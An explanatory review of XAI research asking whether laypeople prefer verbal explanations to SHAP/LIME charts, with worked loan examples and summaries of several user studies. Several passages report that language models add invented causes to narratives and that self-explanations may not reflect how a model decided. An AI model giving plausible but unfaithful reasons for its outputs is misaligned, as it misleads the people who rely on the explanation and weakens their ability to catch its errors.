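# Do users prefer explanations in words to feature attributions, and does that make them better explanations?

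## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what could make one better?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to tell people why an AI model gave a particular output. Much of the field deals with single predictions, such as why a model turned down a loan application or reported a tumour in a scan. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) define "explaining a prediction" as presenting text or pictures that show how the parts of one case relate to the model's output for it. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation is a short list of the patient's symptoms in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the lack of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with her medical knowledge before deciding whether to believe the prediction.

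Explanations of a model's prediction come in two main forms. A feature attribution gives each input (or "feature") a score for its contribution to the prediction. A verbal explanation gives the reasons in sentences. The choice matters most for people with no training in statistics. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation". In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out that the loan applicants, job applicants and students affected are laypeople who can't be expected to know what a score of +0.135 means.

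### Scores for each input

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now the most widely adopted attribution method for data in tables. SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds on joining, averaged over all the ways the team could have formed. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The score of feature *i* is

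$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* ranges over every group of features without *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* is added to the group. The fraction in front weights these changes so that every order of adding features counts equally.

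An invented loan model with two inputs, income and debt, shows how this works. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender approves scores of 0.50 or higher. With neither feature known, the score is 0.30, the average over all applicants. For one applicant, it is 0.50 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone and 0.44 with both, so the lender refuses the loan. The two features can be added in only two orders, and the formula gives each order a weight of one half.

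| Order of joining | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06 |
| Debt, then income | 0.44 − 0.20 = +0.24 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | +0.22 | −0.08 |

The starting value and the scores add up to the prediction (0.30 + 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.44), a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Local accuracy alone does not determine the right scores, since +0.14 for income and 0.00 for debt would also give 0.44. They therefore also require that a feature missing from the case get a score of zero, and that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

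A SHAP score still depends on a convention for handling omitted inputs, as well as on the model. Most models cannot run with the debt left blank, so the software has to fill it in, usually by averaging over other people's debts and often by assuming that debt and income vary independently.

The same result can be presented to the applicant in several ways. A bar chart would start from a line at 0.30, with a bar for income running right to 0.52 and a shorter bar for debt running back left to 0.44. An accurate sentence would read: "From an average score of 0.30, your income raised the result by 0.22 and your debt lowered it by 0.08, which gives 0.44, and approval needs 0.50." A more fluent sentence might read: "Your solid income spoke strongly for you, but your debts, together with the short time you have spent in your present job, left too much doubt about whether you could keep up the payments."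 Time in the job is not an input of this model, but the applicant couldn't tell that from the style of the sentence, and the invented cause arguably makes it the better story. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models do write sentences like this.

SHAP is one of many attribution methods. Another is LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, which makes many altered copies of the case, such as a text with some words removed, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for inputs similar to that case.

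A saliency map shows an attribution as a heatmap over an image or a text. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes how strongly the score for a class, say "dog", responds to a tiny change in each pixel. This takes a single backward pass through the network. The pixels that affect the score most strongly are brightest on the map.

### Where the sentences come from

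The simplest way to produce a verbal explanation is with a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills from the attribution scores. A template could have produced the accurate loan sentence above. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) uses templates for text classifiers. A search procedure finds the words and phrases with the highest scores, and the program inserts them into handwritten sentences. Researchers still choose templates when they want control over the wording. For example, *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for image models, turns Shapley values into noun phrases about the size and shape of structures in the image, with the stated aim of avoiding details that a language model might make up.

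A narrative is prose that a language model writes from the attribution scores. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) call their narratives SHAPstories in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. *Explingo* (2024) uses one language model to write the narrative and another to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

The language model usually gets much more than the scores. The prompt that Van den Bulck and colleagues use contains a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, the applicant's whole profile next to the averages or distributions for accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold, the three features with the largest scores, and instructions on content and style. The model can use this information to write that the applicant asked for 48 months, compared with about 18 months among successful applicants,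 a comparison that no SHAP score contains. It can also use the extra information to give reasons that have no basis in the scores.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, also distinguish a "description", which lists the features, from a "narrative", which connects them into an account of why the model made its prediction. They show both styles for one prediction, in which the model rates a 22-year-old's loan a good risk. The description gives SHAP contributions of +0.13 for the credit amount of 3,632 euros, −0.12 for age, and so on. The narrative explains that the amount pushed the decision toward bad risk and that the applicant's age, with some smaller factors, pulled it back.

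Readers learn only from the narrative that a plus sign here counts toward *bad* risk. Someone who read the description and took plus to mean good would get every direction backwards. Comparing the two texts would therefore test a difference in information as well as wording.

A self-explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer, without an attribution method. The user asks for reasons along with the answer, or the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In the loan case, the lender would give the file to a chatbot and ask for a decision with an explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such text describes how the model reached its decision. They argue that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how the answer came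 about. Asking for an explanation may even change the answer.

Results for one of these sources may not hold for the others, because the texts can go wrong in different ways. A correctly built template is wrong about the model only where the scores are wrong. A narrative can also misreport the scores or add claims that are not in them, but anyone who has the scores can check for this. A self-explanation comes with no scores to check it against.

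The content differs too. When Feldhus and colleagues had GPT-3.5 put heatmaps into words, it added associations, summaries and common-sense reasoning that their templates did not contain, so a reader who prefers the GPT-3.5 text may like these additions rather than the sentences themselves. The thing being explained often differs as well. The narratives of Van den Bulck and colleagues explain random forests, a conventional type of model for tabular data, while a self-explanation concerns the language model that writes it. Finding that laypeople do well with templates about a credit model is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot's explanation of itself helps them.

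*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) is one of the works that compare verbalized attributions with the reasons that language models generate for themselves. Some of the verbalized attributions come from templates that report only the highest-scoring sentence or words.

### What "quality" can mean

Papers in this field call explanations good for at least five different reasons, and they do not always keep the names apart.

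**Fidelity to the attribution** is agreement between a text and the scores behind it. Van den Bulck and colleagues check whether the narrative states the feature values correctly, gets the direction of each influence right, and puts the most important features in the right order. One language model extracts the claims from the narrative without access to the correct answers, and the researchers compare them with the data in the original prompt. Each accuracy is the share of the narrative's claims that are correct. Omissions need a separate count, because "Your income helped" gets a perfect one sign out of one, just as "Your income helped and your debt hurt" gets two out of two.

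Feldhus and colleagues measure what they call coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words a text mentions. In the loan case, a text that mentions only income covers 0.22 of the total 0.30, or about 73%.

**Faithfulness** is agreement with the model itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues instead use "faithfulness" for agreement with SHAP. Feldhus and colleagues call that "explainer-faithfulness", which is more precise because a text can match the scores perfectly while the scores misrepresent the model.

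Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people does not measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. A common one deletes the inputs that the explanation presents as decisive and checks whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this works badly for language models, which may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been deleted. The tests also rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for the user's purpose, rather than simply whether it is faithful, because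 every explanation simplifies the model and so loses something.

**Factual correctness** is whether the statements about the case are true, regardless of what drove the prediction. For example, a payslip shows whether the applicant earns what the letter says. Van den Bulck and colleagues' check on feature values comes close to this, but it compares the text with the applicant's record, which may itself be wrong.

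**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation seems. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. Plausibility also depends on the reader. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a medical explanation full of technical terms may persuade a layperson, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

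**Usefulness** is whether the explanation helps someone do a particular job. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "quality" only for properties of the text, such as coherence, and calls an explanation useful only if it measurably affects later decisions. A common test is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output with the help of its explanations. Feldhus and colleagues, for example, hid the model's output and asked participants to guess it from the input text and one explanation. The job has to be specified each time, because a sentence that tells an applicant which figure to improve may not help an engineer find a bug.

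These five properties often go together, but none guarantees another. Suppose a loan officer is deciding whether to overturn the refusal, and should overturn it because the file wrongly includes another customer's debt of 15,000. Suppose too that the attribution software is faulty and has returned +0.14 for income and 0.00 for debt. In this case, each text below has exactly one of the five properties.

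| What the officer reads | Its one property | Why it lacks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "Income added 0.14 and the debt of 15,000 added nothing." | Fidelity to the attribution | Debt did lower the score, and the applicant does not owe it. The officer finds it hard to believe that a lender's model ignores debt, and the sentence steers her away from the false entry. |
| A printout of every calculation the model ran on the file | Faithfulness | It contains no attribution scores and repeats the false debt. The officer cannot follow it, so it neither convinces nor helps her. |
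| "The applicant applied on a Tuesday." | Factual correctness | The day is not an input and has no score. As a reason for refusal it convinces nobody and helps with nothing. |
| "Two changes of job in one year make the income too uncertain." | Plausibility | The applicant has had one job for nine years, and neither the model nor the attribution includes jobs. The officer lets a wrong refusal stand. |
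| "The applicant's shoe size, 71, decided the matter." | Usefulness | It is false and absurd, and it matches neither the scores nor the model. But this software prints nonsense whenever a prediction is wrong, and the officer has learned to check the papers when she sees it. |

The shoe-size case adapts a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg. They imagine a heatmap method that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with these heatmaps even though the highlights don't reflect anything the model did, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

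Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to contradict this. The two positions seem compatible if the emphasis is on "safely". The nonsense helps the officer only while it keeps coinciding with the model's errors, and the officer can't tell from the text when it stops.

### Preference, trust and reliance

Studies with human participants often measure how people respond to an explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability and how well the person and AI perform together.

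Preference is what people say they would rather have. Researchers can measure it by showing participants a chart and a letter and asking which one they want, or by having them rate each on a scale, as Feldhus and colleagues did with seven-point ratings for helpfulness and ease of understanding. Martens and colleagues asked in their survey whether people find a narrative convincing, which is strictly speaking a question about plausibility, since someone can find a letter convincing and still want the chart.

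Trust is an attitude toward the AI. Rong and colleagues describe it as a mixture of confidence in the model's accuracy, comfort in using it and willingness to let it decide. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model as a whole.

Reliance is what people do with the advice. Its simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the model's. Rong and colleagues list this rate among the measures of trust, so two papers can both report on "trust" even though one measured opinions and the other measured behaviour. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Spillner and colleagues in which self-reported trust differed from reliance.

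An agreement rate by itself also doesn't show whether people were right to rely on the model. Suppose two loan officers each review 100 files, 20 of which carry a wrong recommendation from the model, and each follows the model 90 times. The first overrules ten of the wrong recommendations and accepts the other ten. The second overrules ten correct recommendations, so she accepts all 20 wrong ones and adds ten errors of her own. Both have an agreement rate of 90%, but their overreliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong, is 50% for the first officer and 100% for the second. Researchers can measure this difference only if they know the right answer for each file and count the wrong recommendations separately.

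## Do users prefer explanations in words?

In most studies that compare prose with a chart of attribution scores, more people like the prose. How much this proves depends on what the researchers asked. Some had participants compare the two formats directly, which measures preference. Others asked participants to rate a text without showing them a chart, or compared a chart plus text with the chart alone. A high score in either of these last two designs can be mistaken for a preference for words over charts.

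### Prose against a chart

Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, compared narrative explanations with bar graphs in a pilot study of 20 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person saw six predictions, three about house prices and three about students' results at school. They saw each prediction explained once in a narrative and once in a bar graph, both based on the same SHAP scores. They then rated their agreement with statements about each explanation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

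| Statement | Narrative | Bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| It lets me see how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| It is useful | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| It tells me when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| It is clear and easy to understand | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| It gives enough detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

At the end, 12 participants preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the bar graphs and four had no preference. Eleven found the narratives easier to understand, while five found the graphs easier. Twelve found the narratives more informative, while six chose the graphs.

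A sample of 20 people is too small to settle much. If the 16 participants with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8% of the time. Participants also saw better narratives than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually produced. Zytek and colleagues had the two models write 180 narratives from five different prompts, scored them all for correctness, fluency, completeness and context, and showed participants the ones with the best scores. The average correctness score was 1.21 out of 2 for GPT-3.5 and 1.79 for GPT-4, and a narrative that scores below 2 contains at least one misleading statement or error.

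The widest gap, of more than a full point, was on whether the explanation was detailed enough. Some narratives may have held more information than the graphs, so the gap may not be due to format alone. The language models received only three features for each prediction, but they also received the average value of each feature, and one prompt included an instruction to compare the case with the average.

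Martens and colleagues made a similar comparison with more people. In the last of their four surveys, 68 laypeople played the part of a bank employee and reviewed a model's decisions on loan applicants, four with a SHAPstory and four with a SHAP plot. A majority preferred the stories on each of the four points surveyed: 79.0% for ease of interpretation, 79.4% for confidence in their own understanding, 72.1% for speed, and 85.3% for how likely they would be to use them. However, respondents took about 10.6% longer to answer comprehension questions with the stories than with the plots, so their impression of speed may have been partly mistaken.

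The prompt for the stories told GPT-4 to explain only the most important features, write no more than eight sentences and end with a summary. SHAP gives every feature a score, and Martens and colleagues chose data sets that typically have around 25 to 40 features. A respondent could therefore prefer the story because it gave less detail, regardless of whether they preferred explanations in words.

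Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, found a clear preference for much shorter text. Their language model takes a small set of a classifier's predictions and writes a one-line rule for a group of cases, such as "if the fruit is red, it is an apple". The classifiers in their user study predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Twenty-five people, all studying for at least an undergraduate degree, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. On overall preference, the rules averaged 3.44 and LIME's feature attributions averaged 2.16, a highly significant difference. Participants liked that the rules used "more layman terms", although some called them "not descriptive enough".

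However, the two explanations in that study differed in scope, since LIME gives weights for one person, while a rule covers everyone who meets its condition. Menon and colleagues also included Anchors, a method that finds if-then conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output. Participants found Anchors informative but liked it less overall than MaNtLE, because its conditions applied to so few cases. Anchors and MaNtLE both produce rules, so this preference was about coverage and doesn't show whether people prefer words to numbers.

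### Seeing one format or both

In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of explanation in two ways with the same 56 people. Their model used data from fitness trackers and questionnaires to classify well-being as positive or negative. Participants judged a LIME chart and a paragraph written by the language model LLaMA 3. LLaMA 3 had seen examples of LIME's output but estimated the importance of the features itself. According to the paragraph, the person's low step count and low exertion on a Thursday at four o'clock may have contributed to their negative well-being.

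Participants rated how supportive, easy, efficient and clear an explanation was, from −3 to +3, and the average of these ratings was its score for "pragmatic quality". At first, 25 people saw only the chart and 31 saw only the paragraph. The paragraph scored 0.46 and the chart 0.17, which was not a significant difference. Then everyone saw the two together and rated both. The paragraph's score rose to 1.00 and the chart's fell to −0.16, and the differences in the average and in all four ratings were significant.

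Small groups explain part of the discrepancy. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads shows that the test with separate groups is compatible with anything from half a point in the chart's favour to about 1.1 points in the paragraph's favour. The side-by-side gap of 1.16 points lies just outside that range, which suggests that seeing the formats together widened the gap. This seems natural, since someone who sees only the chart has no easier version to compare it with. Loan applicants who get a single letter from the lender also see only one format, so the side-by-side result probably overstates how much better a paragraph would seem to them.

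In the questionnaire, participants also rated how exciting, interesting, inventive and "leading edge" the explanations were. Both formats averaged near zero or below on these qualities, and they did not differ significantly in either test. People seem to have liked the paragraph for practical reasons.

### Verdicts on a text without a chart

Martens and colleagues report that laypeople found SHAPstories convincing in 93.2% of cases. They surveyed 66 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each respondent read a list of features, the model's prediction and a story, and answered yes or no to whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. No respondent saw a SHAP plot, but the paper's results section calls the stories "more convincing", so it is easy to mistake the figure for a preference over plots.

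Some of the follow-up questions have the same weakness. Of these respondents, 79.7% agreed that they felt more confident in their understanding with the narratives than without them, and 87.5% agreed that they understood faster. They had never seen any of the predictions explained without a narrative, so they had to imagine the alternative.

It is hard to know whether 93.2% is high without a benchmark. Respondents might also have said yes to a bar chart, or to any fluent text about the right student. Another of the surveys gives some idea of how easily a text can convince people. In it, 82 people looked at photographs that an image model had misclassified, such as a lighthouse it labelled a missile. They wrote two lines on what might have caused the mistake, then compared them with GPT-4's explanation.

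For one set of explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 which part of the picture had changed the model's answer when they blurred it. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the lighthouse photograph, the blurred part was a cloud, and GPT-4 suggested that it looked like the trail of a missile launch. Of the respondents, 75.4% found these explanations at least as convincing as their own. When GPT-4 was not told about the blurring and could only guess at the cause, the figure was still 66.8%.

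Evidence about the model therefore added less than nine percentage points. Most of the approval went to texts that only sounded right, so these percentages are better read as measures of plausibility than of preference for a format. The comparison was also between two prose texts and included no charts.

### Text next to a chart

An interface can show both formats at once, so users may not have to choose. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this in August 2026 with 128 people from Prolific. They pre-registered the experiment, putting their plan on public record in advance. It is the largest and most careful of these studies, but they did not ask participants which format they preferred.

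Participants looked at seven visualizations from published work, including a LIME chart for the risk of a heart attack, SHAP scores for a patient's risk of death and a heatmap over a circuit board. Each person saw every visualization twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order of the two versions was random. The text named the type of chart, explained how to read it, applied this to the case and ended with an analogy and a practical implication. After each visualization, participants rated their understanding of how the model works and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

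Adding the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were highly significant, and both averages rose for all seven visualizations. In an earlier run with 63 other people and texts by the older GPT-4o, the gains were 0.43 and 0.30, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one language model.

The gains in perceived understanding ranged from 0.19 to 0.53. The smallest was for highlighted words in a short biography from which a model had predicted the person's job, a visualization that participants already rated highest for understanding. One of the largest was for the picture they found hardest, a SHAP "beeswarm" plot, which shows the scores for a whole data set as a cloud of coloured dots. The differences between visualizations were not statistically significant, though it would make sense for a text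 to help most where the picture is hardest to read.

The texts also gave participants information that wasn't in the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to include any improvements in accuracy that the original studies had reported. The text for the circuit board therefore mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and faulty boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gave participants a reason to trust the system that they couldn't have got from the heatmap, and the circuit board was among the visualizations with the largest gains.

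The sample is also unusual for a study of ordinary users. Of the 128 participants, 59.4% said they used XAI tools at least once a week, perhaps because some took the term to cover any AI tool. Only 75 passed all three checks on attention and honesty, although the gains in this group were almost the same (0.38 and 0.28).

Truss and colleagues measured only perceptions. Their analysis links nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of the 0.26 points) to the rise in perceived understanding. They note that this does not establish causation, because they did not vary perceived understanding separately. If the link is causal, a text could raise trust by making people feel that they understand, even when they don't. Participants' judgments of the texts' helpfulness were also unrelated to how much their own ratings had risen.

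### Charts that did as well as words

Several studies found no advantage for words, or some advantage for charts, but most of them did not compare a narrative with a plot of SHAP scores.

*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) presents a method that explains a prediction with rules, either written out or drawn. Users rated the drawn version 3.62 on average and the written version 3.57, an insignificant difference. In their comments, however, users who had the drawings named the visual display as the biggest advantage.

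The "text" in such comparisons may be far from ordinary prose. In *FIPER*, Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues (2024) designed a chart that combines rules with SHAP scores. They had 15 data-science students compare it with the raw output of a rule-finding program, a string of feature conditions such as "age <= 32.50". Few people would call that an explanation in words, so a preference for the chart in a test like this would be weak evidence against narratives.

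The experiment in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) is a closer match. Online workers rated answers from a conversational search system, which came with explanations of things such as each answer's source and limitations. On average, the choice between textual and visual explanations made no difference to how useful workers rated the answers. They rated answers as more useful with visual explanations when the explanations were accurate, and with textual ones when the explanations were noisy. They gave the highest usefulness ratings to answers with no explanation.

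This single experiment dealt with explanations of search results and did not cover feature attributions. If its result also held for feature attributions, words would have an advantage only when the explanation is poor, which would count against treating preference as a sign of quality.

Laypeople can also find a plain chart acceptable. In *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations with end users, participants chose the kinds of explanation they wanted from cards that showed different forms. Feature attribution for tabular data appeared as a bar chart. All participants understood it intuitively, according to the paper, and they selected it 143 times out of 248 and ranked it near the top. The study did not offer the same scores in sentences, so it does not show whether laypeople prefer bar charts to words.

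*Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a systematic review, reports that visual explanations dominate and that combinations of text and graphics "seem to be preferred in the literature". These findings seem to describe what researchers build, which may reflect habit as much as what users want.

### Data scientists and laypeople

Martens and colleagues also put their questions to 36 data scientists from their own professional network. Of these, 77.8% agreed that the stories were convincing, compared with 93.2% of laypeople. The researchers also asked the data scientists to judge the stories once for their own work and once for a general audience.

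| Statement | Laypeople | Data scientists, for themselves | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident in understanding the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster to reach an understanding | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| A valuable addition that I would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Most of the data scientists did not feel more confident with a story. Six of them saw little added value because the plot and table already held the same information, and some of these six found the plot more intuitive. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct, and one wrote of "postulating beyond the facts". Eighteen thought the stories useful for explaining single predictions to people outside data science.

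Expertise may not fully explain the gap. The data scientists had the SHAP plot and values, while the laypeople had only a list of features and the story, and a story adds less for anyone who already has the scores. The last column shows what the data scientists expected of a general audience, so it isn't evidence about laypeople. The data scientists' agreement that such an audience would gain confidence was 91.7%. If that can be read as a forecast of the share who would, it was too high, because only 79.7% of the actual laypeople said that they did.

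The results of Truss and colleagues fit the idea that the preference depends on practice with these plots. The less often participants used XAI tools, the more the added text raised their ratings of understanding and trust. Education had no such effect on perceived understanding. A technical background alone doesn't seem to turn people against prose. In the study by Paraschou and colleagues, 39 of the 56 participants came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the group still preferred the paragraph when it saw both.

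Experts sometimes understand text better than graphics. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) compared a text, a SHAP chart and a graph that the researchers had designed for users at every level of expertise. The graph did not get significantly higher ratings. Participants with high expertise understood the text better than the graph, but the researchers found no such difference among non-experts. They suspect that people with moderate expertise were most easily persuaded by the graphical design.

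Beginners like narratives best, but their approval may be the least informative about whether an explanation is good. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, cites a finding that people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to "illusory satisfaction" with them.

### How general the preference is

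The evidence that laypeople prefer prose to a SHAP or LIME chart when they see both looks fairly solid, although each study is small. The preference also extends beyond tabular data. Participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) ranked language above feature-importance maps for explaining a driving agent, and clinicians have ranked text above saliency maps. Experts in fields such as medicine may therefore share the laypeople's preference. The clearest exception is people who read attribution plots as part of their work, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes mainly from 36 data scientists who knew the researchers.

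The preference is much less certain for people who get only one explanation, as someone refused a loan usually does. The one study that tested separate groups found no significant difference, but its groups were too small to rule out a sizeable one. Truss and colleagues give good evidence that people feel they understand more with text and a chart than with the chart alone. They did not test the text by itself, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the chart added anything to the text.

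Most of the charts that participants liked less were also technical plots, which data scientists use to inspect their models. The bar graphs in the pilot by Zytek and colleagues were probably the plainest, and participants liked them less than narratives that the researchers had picked for their quality. Laypeople do seem to prefer a good narrative to a technical plot. It is still unclear whether they would also prefer it to a chart simplified and labelled with the same care.

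## Is it the wording or the content that they prefer?

A narrative rarely contains the same information as the plot it is compared with. In the loan case, the bar chart shows a starting value, two bars and a result. A letter that a language model writes from the scores would usually contain more, so an applicant who prefers the letter may like something the model added rather than the wording itself.

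| What the letter adds | Example | How a chart could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with reading the scores | "Your income counted in your favour." | A label at each end of the axis |
| Selection | With 30 inputs, the letter mentions only the three that mattered most. | Three bars instead of 30 |
| Background | "Successful applicants usually owe about half as much." | A mark at the typical debt |
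| A cause | "Your debts leave little money for new payments." | A caption |
| Advice | "Reducing your debt would improve your chances." | A caption |

A study that compares a full letter with a bare chart varies the amount of information as well as the form, because the letter also gives a cause and advice. The scores in the chart contain neither. A score of −0.08 for debt shows how far the debt lowered the result, but not why the model counts debt against people. Applicants may therefore like the letter best for its cause and advice, which have the least support.

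Most of the comparisons that prose won, including the pilot by Zytek and colleagues, don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. The experiment by Truss and colleagues doesn't either, since it compared a chart plus text with the chart alone. The gains were moderate (standardized effects of 0.47 for perceived understanding and 0.39 for trust), but labels on the chart with the same information might have produced them too.

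The choice of chart also matters, because a text that does better than one chart may not do better than another. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that the more advanced SHAP plots show things a standard bar chart does not, such as how the scores add up to the prediction, but this may make them harder to read.

To isolate form, researchers have to put the same content into both formats. A few experiments come close to this.

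### The same scores as a chart and as a list of sentences

The closest is a study of cancer prediction. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, explained the output of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. They varied the content by using two attribution methods, SHAP and a simpler one called Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to a baseline value, here that of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, and records how much the prediction changes:

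$$o_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

*f*(*x*) is the prediction for the patient, and *f*(*x*₋ᵢ) is the prediction with feature *i* at its baseline and everything else unchanged. If we treat an unknown input in the invented loan model as the baseline, income gets 0.44 − 0.20 = +0.24 and debt gets 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06. These scores are easier to explain than SHAP scores because they don't require averaging over orders. However, they add up to 0.18, while the applicant's result is only 0.14 above the starting value.

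The gap can be much larger. One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her difficulty swallowing scored 30.8 points, her age 28.7 and her indigestion 22.1. The six scores displayed add up to about 108 points.

Participants saw the explanations in three versions: SHAP as a chart, Occlusion-1 as a chart, and Occlusion-1 as a list of sentences such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111% (relative to no indigestion)". The two Occlusion-1 versions contained the same numbers and came with identical instructions for reading them, so they differed only in form. Rago and colleagues left out a text version of SHAP because they thought an accurate one would be too hard to follow and a simplified one would misrepresent the method.

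The study ran twice, once with 94 members of the public and once with 69 medical students. Each participant rated two SHAP charts and two Occlusion-1 explanations. Half of the participants saw the Occlusion-1 explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as texts. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they thought they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table gives the differences in points, with an asterisk where they were significant.

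| Change | Felt understanding, public | Felt understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only: SHAP chart to Occlusion-1 chart | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.39 | +0.57* |
| Form only: Occlusion-1 chart to Occlusion-1 text | +1.06* | −0.09 | +0.36 | −0.37 |
| Both: SHAP chart to Occlusion-1 text | +0.80* | +0.67* | +0.46* | +0.23 |

Among the public, changing from chart to text raised felt understanding by about a point, while using the simpler method in a chart did not raise it. The medical students did not show this pattern. Their ratings rose with the simpler method, though only the rise in trust was significant, and they trusted the text slightly less than the chart with the same numbers (5.66 against 6.03 on average). Rago and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference for Occlusion-1 may be a preference for text, which fits the public's results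 better than the students'.

The form-only comparison is also the least precise of the three. It compares different people, since no participant saw Occlusion-1 in both formats, and the gain of 1.06 points among the public could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 1.94.

Rago and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanations, by asking them which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages they had just seen. They found no evidence that participants did better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. Only the students who saw Occlusion-1 scored reliably above chance, with about 39% correct. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the feature with the largest score at least three times out of four. They could do this by finding the longest bar or the biggest number, without knowing what it measured.

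This test doesn't compare words with charts, though, because the researchers combined the two Occlusion-1 formats in the analysis. The public felt they understood the text better, but we don't know whether they did.

### Three kinds of content in two displays

A larger experiment varied both the content and the form of explanations. Delaunay's doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (2024), describes the study in full, and the study later appeared in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* (2025). The 280 participants, recruited through Prolific, judged either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's risk of obesity. They made a first guess, saw an AI model's prediction with an explanation, and could then change their answer.

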